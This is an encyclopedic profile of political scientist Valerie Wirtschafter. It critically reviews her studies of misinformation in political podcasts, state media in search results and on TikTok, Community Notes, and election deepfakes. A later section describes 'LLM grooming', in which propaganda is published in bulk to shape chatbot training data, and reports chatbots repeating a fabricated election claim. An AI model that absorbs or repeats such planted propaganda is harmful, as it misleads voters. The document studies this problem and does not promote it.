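# Valerie Wirtschafter on AI, misinformation and elections

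## Training and the studies of political podcasts, 2021 to 2023

Valerie Wirtschafter is a political scientist who measures how false claims and state propaganda reach the public through newer media. She is a fellow in the Foreign Policy program and the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Her first large studies covered political podcasts. She has since studied state media in search results, Community Notes (the corrections that users of X, formerly Twitter, write and rate), and AI-generated media and chatbots.

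Wirtschafter's early career was in Latin American affairs. In her CV, Wirtschafter (2023) lists a 2012 degree in history and Latin American studies from Bowdoin College, two years at the consultancy Global Health Strategies, and a year as a research associate at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. At the Council, she supported work on Latin America and on women in foreign policy. She received her doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2021. Her dissertation, *The people formerly known as the audience*, was about new media and violence in Brazil, particularly the political effects of crowdsourced news about violence. Brookings hired her as a senior data analyst before she finished the degree, and by September 2023 she was a fellow. According to her Brookings profile, *Valerie Wirtschafter*, she also oversees the institution's use of data science and co-led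 the drafting of its principles for generative AI.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. The podcast studies measure misinformation, because a researcher with a transcript can often judge whether a statement is false but rarely what the speaker knew. Wirtschafter called it "unsubstantiated and false claims", which covers statements that had no evidence behind them at the time as well as false ones.

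How much false content a medium carries (prevalence) is different from how many people hear it (exposure) and whether hearing it changes what they think or do (effect). A show can repeat a falsehood every day to almost nobody, or to millions of people who already believed it. Wirtschafter's podcast data are good evidence of prevalence and rough evidence of exposure. They contain no evidence of effect, although she sometimes wrote as if they did.

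### The 2020 election on the most popular shows

Most research on online misinformation had tracked links to unreliable websites, a method that does not work on podcasts because they consist of hours of talk. Listeners also cannot post a rebuttal under an episode as they can under a tweet. In *The challenge of detecting misinformation in podcasting*, published by Brookings in August 2021, Wirtschafter described a first attempt to study misinformation in podcasts. She used software to compare transcripts of more than 8,000 episodes of popular political podcasts with claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had assessed, and found potentially false information in more than a tenth of the episodes.

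She and Chris Meserole, the initiative's director of research, then narrowed the question to claims that fraud had cost Donald Trump the 2020 presidential election. Brookings published their study in January 2022. They picked 23 political commentary series from Apple's list of the 100 most popular podcasts in November 2020 and could get episodes for 20 of them. They searched the transcripts for phrases such as "stolen election" and "sharpies" (after a rumor about felt-tip pens and ballots in Arizona). Two people read every match, and a third settled disagreements. An episode counted only if a host or guest promoted the claim rather than just reporting it.

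Their sample held 1,490 episodes released between August 20, 2020, when Joe Biden accepted the Democratic nomination, and January 6, 2021, when Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. Of these, 393 endorsed a misleading election claim. Most of the 393 came out on or after election day. They made up 344 of the 666 episodes released from then on, compared with 49 of the 824 released earlier.

The figure of "more than half of all episodes" gives more weight to series that published more, so it doesn't describe the typical political podcast. Six of the 20 series had no such episodes, among them *Pod Save America* and *The Daily Show*. *Bannon's War Room*, the show of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, had 127, nearly a third of the total, largely because it produced 263 episodes in under five months. Without Bannon, the share for the whole period drops from 26% to 22%. If each series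 counts equally, the average is about 19%. Wirtschafter and Meserole also noted that the shows that endorsed fraud claims most often were the ones that published most after the election. The episode count is the right measure of how much of this material was on offer, but the number of series, 14 out of 20, is a better measure of how many popular hosts went along with it.

They had to use proxies for exposure because Apple does not release download numbers. The episodes with false election claims that also ran on YouTube had 14 million views there. The hosts who shared such claims had a combined total of over 40 million Twitter followers, though this counts people who followed several hosts more than once.

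### How *Audible reckoning* worked

Brookings published the larger study, *Audible reckoning*, in February 2023, with Wirtschafter as its sole author. She wanted a sample that nobody could accuse her of picking by hand, so she started with two of Apple's Top 100 lists, from November 2020 and April 2021. She kept the talk shows that described themselves with words like "politics" or "news" or had recently covered a political topic, then added the political shows that Apple recommended to listeners of those series, for a total of 79. *The Joe Rogan Experience*, perhaps the most popular podcast, is missing because Spotify had exclusive rights to it and it had no public feed.

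Podcasters publish through RSS feeds, files that tell podcast apps where to find a show's audio. Wirtschafter downloaded the episodes still available in the feeds in January 2022 and transcribed them with Microsoft's speech-to-text service, using YouTube captions for some shows, which produced 36,603 transcripts. The service got roughly 75 to 80% of the words right. Most of its errors were in names, so her search terms include "ivor mechtin" alongside ivermectin, the anti-parasitic drug that some hosts promoted against COVID-19.

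She used two methods to find false claims in this text. The first relied on 17,061 published fact-checks, 11,087 from PolitiFact and 5,974 from Snopes. The report's summary uses the word "evaluations" for these, which makes them sound like judgments by her own team. The second method relied on two lists, one for election fraud and one for COVID-19, with 184 words and phrases in total. She compiled them from news reports, existing research and her own knowledge of the subject. The lists let her catch claims whose wording no fact-checker had quoted.

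The fact-checks required some mathematics. An average claim ran to 17 words and an average transcript to 9,734, so a direct comparison would have been useless. Her program instead moved a window, 30% longer than the claim, along each transcript and compared the words inside it with the claim at every step. It turned both texts into vectors, lists of numbers in which each word has its own coordinate, and calculated the cosine of the angle between them:

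similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A is the vector for the claim and B is the vector for the window. The score is 0 if the texts share no words and approaches 1 as their wording becomes more similar. Wirtschafter had developed the approach with co-authors in research on false news from political leaders in the Global South. She discarded matches that scored below 0.5, where, by her account, their quality fell quickly. At least two coders then read each remaining match, and a third reviewed the 3% of claims on which they disagreed.

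Wirtschafter (2023), in *Appendices for Audible Reckoning*, gives an example of why the last step was necessary. In April 2021 Biden said that at a gun show "you can buy whatever you want and no background check". PolitiFact judged that he had exaggerated, so his sentence went onto the list. The program found nearly the same words in an episode of *The Sean Hannity Show* and scored the match at 0.781, well above the cutoff. But the host had repeated Biden's claim in order to refute it, adding "thats completely a lie". A cosine score measures shared vocabulary, and a few words of denial barely change it. The coders read the wider transcript and did not count the episode as sharing that claim.

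The study counted a claim by a guest on the July 17, 2020, episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* that Bank of America was giving a billion dollars to Black Lives Matter. PolitiFact published its correction on July 23. The study therefore includes claims that turned out to be false, even if the speaker could not have looked up a correction that day.

Coders paid more attention to timing when they judged claims about COVID-19. They did not count praise for hydroxychloroquine, an anti-malaria drug, as false if it came before US regulators withdrew the drug's emergency authorization in June 2020. They never counted the theory that the virus had leaked from a laboratory by accident. They treated "I think masks are child abuse" as an opinion but counted "masks will kill you" as false. If a host did not challenge a guest's false claim, they counted the host as sharing it.

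### What the counts showed

Of the 79 series, 56 (71%, though the summary gives "nearly 70%") shared at least one unsubstantiated or false claim. Such claims appeared in 1,863 episodes, or about one in 20. That rate is half that of the 2021 pilot, but the two are not directly comparable because the later study covered more shows, used more fact-checks, and had people read its matches.

The ten series with the highest rates of false or unsubstantiated claims, all with conservative hosts, produced over 60% of the claims that Brookings counted. Twelve series shared more than 50 claims each. Bannon's show again ranked first, with false or unsubstantiated claims in close to a fifth of its 1,750 episodes, or somewhat under 350, though it supplied less than 5% of the sample. Of the episodes from Top 100 shows, 7.5% contained a false claim, compared with 2.7% from shows that entered the sample as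 Apple recommendations, so the recommendations seem to have mattered less than might be expected.

Wirtschafter also repeated the election analysis on the wider sample. Fraud claims appeared in 3% of episodes before election day and in more than 28% between election day and January 6. Among shows that had been in Apple's Top 100 at the time, the post-election figure was still over 50%, in line with the January 2022 result. Including less popular shows roughly halved it.

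One in eight episodes about COVID-19 contained a false or unsubstantiated claim, most often for an unproven treatment. Nobody in the sample endorsed the story that vaccines contain microchips. Hosts instead relied on preprints, research papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, and either misread them or accepted the ones they liked and dismissed the others. Wirtschafter conceded that sorting true from false during the pandemic had been "complicated and occasionally counterproductive", and cited Facebook's ban on the laboratory-leak theory, which the company later reversed.

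The most contentious number in the report is its partisan ratio. Podcasters shared false claims by conservative figures 681 times and false claims by liberal figures 16 times. But fact-checkers examine conservative politicians more often, and of the fact-checked claims that came up in the podcasts, 928 originated with conservative figures and 254 with liberal ones. Wirtschafter tried to offset this imbalance by multiplying the 16 by four, which gave a ratio of about 11 to one.

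That figure has two problems. The report's list of findings presents it as how much more likely conservative podcasters are than liberal ones to share false claims, but the calculation compares the politicians whose claims they repeated. The figure also doesn't adjust for how much each side published. The series in Wirtschafter's appendices add up to about 25,400 episodes from conservative hosts and 6,900 from liberal ones. If hosts mostly repeat their own side's politicians, correcting for volume would shrink the gap to something like three to one, a real but much smaller difference. With only 16 cases on the liberal side, neither ratio is very precise. The sorting of hosts is also rough. It relies mainly on whom they follow on Twitter, and it puts *The Lincoln Project*, the podcast of a group of anti-Trump Republicans, among the conservatives.

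Conservative hosts also corrected more false claims. Ben Shapiro refuted false claims in nearly 50 episodes, more than anyone else in the sample, and in around 20 of those episodes the claims came from his own side.

### Objections

Conservative outlets attacked the project. Issues & Insights (2022) responded to Brookings' *A new data set for better monitoring of the political podcast ecosystem*, Wirtschafter and Meserole's public database of the same 79 series, and complained that all her examples of misinformation were positions that conservatives hold. The complaint fairly described her 2021 article, whose sample claims concerned immigrants, voter rolls in Iowa and Democrats' views on abortion. The 2023 report's count of claims by party partly addressed the complaint, but it had the weaknesses just described.

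HotAir's *Next up for censorship* (2023) disputed that a research team could decide what counts as "unsubstantiated", and cited the official advice on masks, which officials had reversed. The coding rules answer much of this objection, since coders left out opinions and waited for guidance to change before marking a claim as false. The objection is stronger against the keyword lists than against the fact-checks, because Wirtschafter chose the terms herself and the election list consists largely of phrases from stories about fraud against Trump. A search for those phrases finds mostly one side's falsehoods, and the matches counted toward the overall totals by series.

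Wirtschafter described her figures as "the lowest possible floor", which is probably right for the 79 series. The method missed false claims that no fact-checker had examined and no keyword covered, as well as those the software had garbled, while reading by hand removed most false alarms. The rule about unchallenged guests raises the figures, though, and some listeners would not call silence an endorsement. Deleted episodes are also missing from the data. In September 2023, Wirtschafter, Jessica Brandt, Bret Schafer and Peter Benzoni noted in Brookings' *Echoes across the airwaves* that Charlie Kirk's feed kept only his latest 100 episodes, so most of what he had said about the war in Ukraine was unavailable. Their study is also some evidence that the method does not always produce alarming results. Of 1,885 episodes about Ukraine, only 4 to 7% endorsed any of four Kremlin narratives, and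 many conservative hosts rejected them outright.

The studies contain very little evidence about listeners. The ten series with the highest rates had 28 million followers on Facebook and Twitter, again with double counting. Wirtschafter compared listeners' reviews with each show's record. Written comments were somewhat more negative for shows with more false claims, but star ratings showed no clear pattern. Neither measure shows whether anyone changed their mind. Yet she wrote that podcasters had helped to erode trust in health professionals, and in 2022 she and Meserole linked vaccine misinformation on podcasts to "unnecessary deaths". Both claims may be true, but a study of transcripts cannot establish them.

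### Recommendations to apps and regulators

Podcast apps mostly play audio hosted on other companies' servers, so a show that Apple drops can still be played elsewhere. In *Policy recommendations for addressing content moderation in podcasts* (Brookings, April 2022), Wirtschafter and Meserole therefore treated what an app should play and what it should promote as separate questions. Spotify banned podcasts that said vaccines cause death, but a show that blamed them for mass infertility broke no rule. Wirtschafter and Meserole thought Spotify could keep playing such a show but leave it out of its recommendations. Apple's rules were 188 words long and banned "mean-spirited" content without defining it. The two wanted clearer rules, a simple way to report an episode and a published procedure for appealing a ban. They also suggested that some apps try out comments and votes.

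Wirtschafter repeated these proposals in 2023 and added one for episode transcripts, which new software had made easy to produce. She named Community Notes as one model for letting listeners supply context. She wanted regulators to make the large apps disclose their moderation policies and the basics of how their recommendations work, and to make the larger podcasts disclose who funds them. She also wrote that governments should not prohibit legal speech or press apps to remove it. HotAir worried that Apple and Google would suppress speech as the government's agents. Her proposals rule out such pressure but leave the companies free to remove legal speech on their own.

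There is little sign that these proposals changed the industry. Apple widened its reporting categories, but it had done so by the time the first recommendations appeared. Five months after the 2023 report, Lever (2023) found in *US podcast misinformation goes largely unchecked* that podcasts were still spreading false claims about elections and vaccines to millions of Americans. Tech Policy Press' *Tracing the antiestablishment shift among podcasts and the role of platforms* noted that Apple and Spotify had content rules, but that it was unclear whether they enforced them. In 2024 Apple introduced automatic transcripts and Spotify opened comments on episodes. Both features were on Wirtschafter's list, though an app might also add them for commercial reasons. Brookings says her work in general has "reshaped policy at leading tech companies", but does not name a company or a policy.

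## Chinese and Russian state media, from search results to AI answers, 2022 to 2026

During the podcast research, Wirtschafter also studied state media, news outlets that a government funds or controls, such as China's CGTN and Russia's RT. She and her co-authors wanted to know how often people come across these outlets when they search for information. They identified who had published each page but did not judge whether it was true. Because some state media content is accurate, their figures do not measure the amount of misinformation.

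### Why state outlets rank high

A search engine ranks the pages in its index by relevance, the publisher's standing and freshness, which seems to count for most in news search. A government with a big enough newsroom can therefore reach the top of the results without hacking. Schafer's explanation, in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *China Excels in Google Rankings on Xinjiang and Covid-19 Searches*, was that Chinese state outlets publish on Xinjiang every day and Western media and think tanks do not. Brandt made a similar point in CyberScoop's *Chinese state media propaganda found in 88% of Google, Bing news searches*, saying that a newspaper will debunk a conspiracy theory once and move on, while Beijing's outlets can keep repeating it. State outlets can also do without paywalls.

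Chinese and Russian state media have the biggest advantage in data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable pages that whoever publishes on them dominates the search results. Breaking news creates a data void until reporters have covered the story. A phrase that hardly anyone except propagandists uses can remain a data void for much longer.

### Twelve search terms over 120 days

In *Winning the Web*, Brandt, Schafer, Wirtschafter, Elen Aghekyan and Adya Danaditya measured how much Chinese state media people would find through online searches. Brookings published the report in May 2022 with the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a German Marshall Fund program that tracks foreign influence. Every day from November 1, 2021, to February 28, 2022, the researchers searched for seven terms about Xinjiang, the region where China has interned Uyghurs on a mass scale, and five about the origins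 of COVID-19. They recorded the first page of results on Google Search, Google News, Bing Search and Bing News, and the top ten on YouTube, then compared the publishers with the Alliance's list of Chinese state outlets.

State outlets supplied 11,191 of the 70,042 results, or 16%. Their share was 25% on both Google News and YouTube and 18% on Bing News, but 8% on Google Search and 5% on Bing Search. These are counts of appearances, so a video that stayed in the top ten for a month counted about 30 times.

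The 16% depends heavily on the choice of search terms. Chinese state-linked accounts promote the phrases "Xinjiang debunked" and "Xinjiang terrorism" on social media, and those two terms produced 45% of all the state results. The five neutral Xinjiang terms returned an average of 6.5 state results per day across the five services, out of about 49. That share, roughly 13%, is still a lot for someone whose search shows no interest in Beijing's point of view.

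State outlets also appeared much more often for some neutral terms than for others. They appeared almost every day for "Adrian Zenz", an anthropologist they often attack, but only 13 times in four months for "Uyghur". Someone who searched for the people instead of the place would have seen almost no state media.

Results for the term "Xinjiang" itself depended heavily on the service and the measure. At least one state outlet appeared in news search on 106 of the 120 days and on YouTube on 118, but none appeared in ordinary web search. On November 9, 2021, Bing News had state outlets in second, third, fifth and sixth place. Brandt and colleagues described this as a fairly standard day, although they counted only 26 other days when state content was as prominent. On Google News, state outlets came fourth, sixth and seventh on December 14, and the researchers found only five other days as bad.

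The 88% in CyberScoop's headline comes from the 106 days. It covers only one of the 12 terms and combines Google News with Bing News, though the headline makes it sound like a finding about news searches in general. Across all 12 terms, state outlets had about 22% of the news results.

Chinese state media made up 8% of results for the COVID-19 terms, compared with 22% for the Xinjiang terms. Brandt and colleagues suggested that this was because reliable outlets had written far more about the pandemic and technology companies had worked harder on health information, but they acknowledged that they were speculating after the fact.

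Two of the COVID-19 search terms show how freshness and data voids affect results. Unit 731 was a Japanese biological weapons unit in the Second World War. Chinese officials brought it up to cast suspicion on Fort Detrick, a US Army laboratory they blamed for the coronavirus. Web search returned no state media for "Unit 731" on any day, presumably because historians and journalists had covered the subject for decades. Google News, which looks for recent articles, returned about five state results a day. The phrase "EVALI virologist" comes from a theory that tied EVALI, a lung injury linked to vaping, to American research on viruses. Hardly anyone else used the phrase, so web search returned state media on 111 days, while Bing News returned nothing.

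A high search rank is weak evidence of exposure, as YouTube's results for "Fort Detrick" show. State channels held more than half of the top ten results on average, and first place on 102 days. One CGTN video ranked first 78 times but had fewer than 27,000 views, so either few people searched for the term or few clicked on the video.

The count also missed state content that other sites had republished. Xinhua, China's state news agency, has agreements with news organizations abroad, some of which repost its articles word for word without clearly naming the source. The team searched its results for headlines identical to those of Chinese state articles and found 65 on 19 outlets in 16 countries. Including these would have raised the total by nearly 10%. The *Helsinki Times*, an English-language site in Finland, appeared in results for "Xinjiang debunked" on 119 of 120 days, mostly with a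 single Xinhua article about foreign diplomats who "debunk lies". On YouTube, including 16 influencers whom the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had linked to Beijing would have added another 27% to the state total.

### Placement or manipulation?

The report is subtitled "How Beijing exploits search results", but its evidence shows only that state content ranked high. Brandt and colleagues conceded that they had not established a deliberate effort to capture search terms, and that the volume and freshness of the content might explain the results. Their data fit that explanation fairly well. The amount of state content barely changed over the four months, even during the Beijing Winter Olympics, when a campaign to flood the results would have made the most sense. Chinese accounts did spread phrases such as "Xinjiang debunked", and people who then searched for them got mostly state pages,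 but that could happen whether or not anyone in Beijing was thinking about search engines.

The team wanted search engines to label Chinese state media sites and link republished articles to the original, but did not ask companies to remove state media. In a shorter article for Brookings, Brandt and Wirtschafter argued that removal would deprive users of a flawed but important source on Chinese society. The report proposed notices for contested terms, similar to those Google already showed when results on a breaking story were changing quickly. It also recommended that search engines explain how they rank state content and show similar results for closely related terms. Earlier in 2022, Brandt and Wirtschafter had found that Google News was more likely to show Russian state content for "Kiev" than for "Kyiv". The report advised news organizations to reconsider agreements with state agencies,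 and activists and researchers to find out which words the public searches for.

A Bing spokesperson told CyberScoop that Microsoft was reviewing the findings. According to Brookings, Microsoft also said it would consider labeling state-sponsored content and would publish a report on its work against state disinformation. Google said outside research showed that its search results were consistently high quality. In these statements, neither company promised the kind of restrictions it had placed on Russian outlets after the invasion of Ukraine. Google had removed those outlets from Google News, and Microsoft had limited links to RT and Sputnik on Bing to users who were clearly looking for them. Both companies give money to Brookings, which disclosed this under the article.

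### Russian accounts on TikTok

Wirtschafter's *Tracing the rise of Russian state media on TikTok* (Brookings, 2024) appeared just after Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, when the debate was mostly about Chinese influence. She found 70 Russian state-affiliated accounts on TikTok, partly by looking up outlets on the Alliance's list and partly by checking whom those accounts followed. She compared them with Russian state accounts on X and the messaging app Telegram through March 24, 2024.

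The TikTok accounts posted two or three times a day on average in 2023 and four or five times in early 2024. Accounts on X and Telegram were far more numerous and posted three to four times as often. Wirtschafter measures engagement as the total of views, likes, shares and comments. On TikTok, it rose from about 6 million a day in 2023 to 13 million in 2024 because the accounts posted more, not because engagement per post rose.

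An average TikTok post drew about 100,000 engagements, 3.5 times as many as a Telegram post and 20 times as many as one on X. Of the 50 most popular posts of early 2024, 44 were on TikTok. Because each platform counts views differently, Wirtschafter also compared TikTok with X excluding views, and TikTok's average was still 13 times as high. But the TikTok accounts belonged mainly to media outlets, journalists and influencers, while the lists for X and Telegram included many more embassies and politicians, whose posts probably interest fewer people. Her figures also imply that TikTok had only about 12,000 of the more than 300,000 posts, so its lead in total audience, if it had one, must have been much smaller than its lead per post.

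Only 5% of the posts on TikTok, 4% on X and 1% on Telegram mentioned US politics. Wirtschafter identified them with a list of keywords that included "Biden" and "stolen election" but also "NATO" and its Spanish abbreviation, "OTAN", so some of these posts were probably about the war in Ukraine. Others focused on Joe Biden's age, protests over Gaza, and the commentator Tucker Carlson's interview with Vladimir Putin. Of the 30 most popular TikTok posts about US politics, 22 came from Spanish-language accounts. RT en Español alone posted nearly 3,000 times in 2023. She pointed out that Spanish speakers are an important group of American voters, but the accounts also serve Latin America and Spain, and her data do not show where the viewers lived.

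Wirtschafter was more careful about effects here than in her podcast work. She wrote that the growth on TikTok did not necessarily mean the posts would influence voters, and cited research finding that Russian Twitter accounts in 2016 reached a small, concentrated audience and did not measurably change beliefs. She thought propaganda might still affect whether people act on beliefs they already hold, which she was studying separately. She wanted TikTok to give researchers more data, and she urged officials to rebut Russian claims on the app instead of avoiding it. She argued that selling TikTok to an American company would not reduce Russian interest in the app.

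### State media in AI answers

By 2025 many people were asking chatbots questions. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Developers collect that text mostly from the web, so it can include state media, which can then influence the chatbot's answers. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so state media that ranks high in search results can end up in the reply. Other researchers have tested how often state media affects chatbots' answers, and their results seem to contradict each other.

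In October and November 2025, researchers for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. The think tank's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reported that 57% of the answers cited state-aligned media. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, got a more reassuring result. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by China, Iran, Russia or their allies. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

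FDD counted links, while NPR and NewsGuard checked whether answers were correct. A chatbot can link to a state outlet while rejecting its claim, or cite it for an undisputed fact. FDD also asked broad questions, such as what the "One China" policy is, and ended every prompt with "Cite your sources", which probably produced more links and so more chances of a state-aligned one. Its definition of state-aligned media matters even more, because it included Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds and which, by FDD's count, chatbots cited for 52% of questions. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, counted only sources attributable to the Russian state and found them in 18% of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions worded to demand support for a pro-Russian view, much as loaded search terms had returned more Chinese state media in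 2022.

FDD noted that the cited articles were often more one-sided than the chatbot's own text, so the links still matter to readers who click on them. NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a false story than when it succeeded.

NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, which most chatbot tests don't do. It counted a search as failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, and an AI answer as failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. On that measure, chatbots did better than search engines, but the AI-written summaries that appear above search results did worse. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, while Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that the questions were unlike normal use and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.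 The comparison between products is rough because NPR used only 30 questions, all in English.

### Grooming and data voids

Some researchers suspect that Russia publishes propaganda in bulk so that AI models will absorb it, a tactic they call LLM grooming. NewsGuard popularized the idea in March 2025 with a report that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a peer-reviewed audit from April 2025, found a much lower rate. It tested four chatbots with 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only 4 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a falsehood. The paper criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for lumping together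 answers that repeated a claim and answers that flagged it as disinformation.

In the audit, Pravda links appeared almost only when the prompt closely matched an obscure Pravda story. The researchers concluded that data voids explained this better than grooming. But the two are hard to separate, because when a propaganda site invents an event, no one else will have written about it, and the invention creates a data void. The researchers accepted that data voids can be artificial. Their 13 prompts are too few to rule out grooming.

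State media can also influence an answer that doesn't link to it. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, summarized six studies that American researchers published together in *Nature*. The researchers found text scripted by China's Publicity Department in common training datasets, and showed that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, described China much more favorably in Chinese than in English. In a comparison of 37 countries, LLMs' answers were more favorable to governments that tightly control the media when the question was in the country's own language. The researchers thought this was a by-product of training and not a deliberate operation, but worried that governments would learn to exploit it. Tests that count links or use only English prompts would miss this influence.

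### The Talarico video

The false stories in NPR's test had already been fact-checked, so a chatbot with web search had a chance of finding a correction, which is harder with a new story. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. The man in the video claimed to be a former student of Talarico's. The next day, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported that the real former student had said he was not the man in the video. The video was probably AI-generated, and the research company Graphika linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers.

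Brandt, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, described what followed in the council's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Nearly 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter.

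Brandt argued that chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer" and helped it reach far more people than a social media post could. The point about authority is plausible, but she had no figures for how many people had asked a chatbot about Talarico, while the video drew more than 850,000 viewers in its first day, before X suspended the account. She also thought it unclear whether Storm-1516 had targeted chatbots or just benefited from them, as she and Wirtschafter had been unsure about Chinese outlets in 2022. She again proposed a similar remedy, that AI companies should make their chatbots warn users when information is scarce or poorly sourced, especially close to an election. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms, but neither answered NewsGuard's questions about the video.

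## AI-generated content in the elections of 2024

Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video from a user's prompt, reached a mass audience when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Countries with more than 41% of the world's population were due to hold elections in 2024, and many commentators predicted that AI would flood those elections with falsehoods. Much of the worry was about deepfakes, which are audio, images or video generated or altered by AI to make it seem that a person said or did something they did not. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, likened deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb, as Calvet-Bademunt recalled in an article on these fears.

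Wirtschafter thought that the predicted flood of AI-generated content had not arrived by early 2024. In *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*, which Brookings published that January, she looked for evidence of it by counting how often people mentioned AI when correcting false claims. She could not count AI-generated posts directly because social media companies had restricted researchers' access and good fakes are hard to recognize.

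Wirtschafter searched the Community Notes data, which X publishes in full, for terms such as "deepfake", "Midjourney" and "artificial intelligence". They appeared in a little over 1% of the more than 300,000 notes that users had written over the previous year, and the number of such notes had grown since ChatGPT's release. She also searched PolitiFact's fact-checks of about 1,300 claims it had rated false since that release, and found such terms in 6% of them. When reliable news was scarce, people were still sharing old or unrelated photos and videos with false descriptions.

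Wirtschafter considered both figures undercounts because volunteers and fact-checkers have time for only a small part of what circulates. This is a better reason to think the number of fakes is too low than to think their share is, since the same people also miss most falsehoods made without AI. The share is too low only if AI content escapes notice more often than other false content, which is plausible. Her keywords could also have inflated the figure. They included "AI" and "generated", so they might match a note about an AI company or the revenue a business had generated. They would also match a note that wrongly called a real photo AI. She checked a sample of 200 notes for terms she had missed but did not describe a check for false matches.

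### How Community Notes works

Most of the notes in her count never appeared under a post. Twitter started the system in January 2021 as a US pilot called Birdwatch, according to *Beyond Community Notes* (2025). New contributors can only rate notes until they earn the right to write them by rating well. A note becomes public if enough contributors with "different perspectives" rate it helpful. The software infers perspectives from past ratings, so a note needs support from people who have often disagreed, not just a simple majority.

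In *Future Challenges for Online, Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, a 2023 article for the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Wirtschafter and Sharanya Majumder analyzed 52,000 notes and 1.3 million ratings from the system's start to February 2023. Only 7% of the notes had reached "helpful" status, although the share rose from 4% to 12.5% after Twitter began showing notes to all US users in October 2022. About 80% of note writers had never written a helpful one. Before the expansion, accounts that the researchers classed as liberal received about half of the public notes, while conservative accounts received 24%. Afterward, the gap shrank to around 12 percentage points.

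Wirtschafter and Majumder then read the 929 tweets with public notes that were still online. The most common reason for a note, in almost one in five cases, was a doctored or misleading image, video or quotation. They expected generative AI to worsen this problem and doubted that ordinary users would recognize good fakes.

The notes did not seem to make people delete their tweets. By mid-March 2023, about 70% of the tweets with public notes had disappeared, compared with 71% of those whose notes had stayed hidden. This is a weak test because tweets that attract a successful note probably differ from the others in many ways, and Twitter probably removed some of the missing tweets itself. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites another study in which notes halved reposts of inaccurate posts and raised the chance of deletion by up to 80%. Twitter's own research agreed with that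 study, so the 2023 result on deletion is probably wrong.

Wirtschafter and Majumder predicted more successfully that the need for consensus would cause problems on election claims. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of X's public data, found that notes cover a wide range of posts, including spam and advertisements, but run into difficulty on polarizing topics. The improvement in the share of helpful notes did not last either. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) put the share at 10% and falling. It also found that people write more notes after one of theirs becomes public, so a low success rate may drive contributors away. Wirtschafter and Majumder had suggested experimenting with a lower threshold for agreement, or with senior users who could overrule the crowd on the worst posts, as on Wikipedia.

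### The Slovak recording

Although Wirtschafter found little AI content overall, she argued that a single well-timed fake could do damage. Her main example was an audio clip that spread two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-NATO party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the election and buy votes from the Roma minority. Fact-checkers soon noticed odd wording and unnatural speech rhythms.

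Slovak law bans campaigning in the last 48 hours before a vote, which made the clip hard to rebut. Officials could say only that the clip concerned the chairman of one of the parties, according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*. Meta's rules on manipulated media covered wholly faked video but not audio. Fact-checkers eventually got the post labeled on Meta's platforms, but the clip kept spreading elsewhere.

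Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and some newspapers asked whether this was the first election swung by deepfakes. Wirtschafter wrote that AI interference had "upended" the election, which is more than the evidence supports, though she did not say that the clip had decided the result. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reported in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that tens of thousands of people heard the recording, but it is unknown how many changed their vote.

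In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) called the idea of an election swung by deepfakes reductive. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation, so Fico already had a receptive audience. Commentators had pointed to Šimečka's lead in the exit polls, but De Nadal and Jančárik suggested that Fico's distrustful supporters had avoided the pollsters. The people questioned in the exit polls had also voted after the clip came out, so a gap between those polls and the count cannot show that the clip changed votes.

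But De Nadal and Jančárik did not want to dismiss the harm. The clip seems to have circulated widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels, and prominent politicians shared it. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* goes further and argues that the clip played a key role in bringing out disenchanted voters, but describes its analysis as speculative because data were lacking. The motive is also uncertain, and according to the International Press Institute, it may never be known unless the Slovak authorities identify the source.

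### The Argentine recording and the liar's dividend

Wirtschafter's other case involved recordings that may not have been AI-generated. Shortly before the first round of Argentina's 2023 presidential election, audio clips spread in which Carlos Melconian seemed to speak crudely about women and offer government jobs in exchange for sex. Melconian was presidential candidate Patricia Bullrich's choice for economy minister. Bullrich said someone had made the clips with "voices and artificial intelligence". The Buenos Aires Times could not confirm whether they were genuine.

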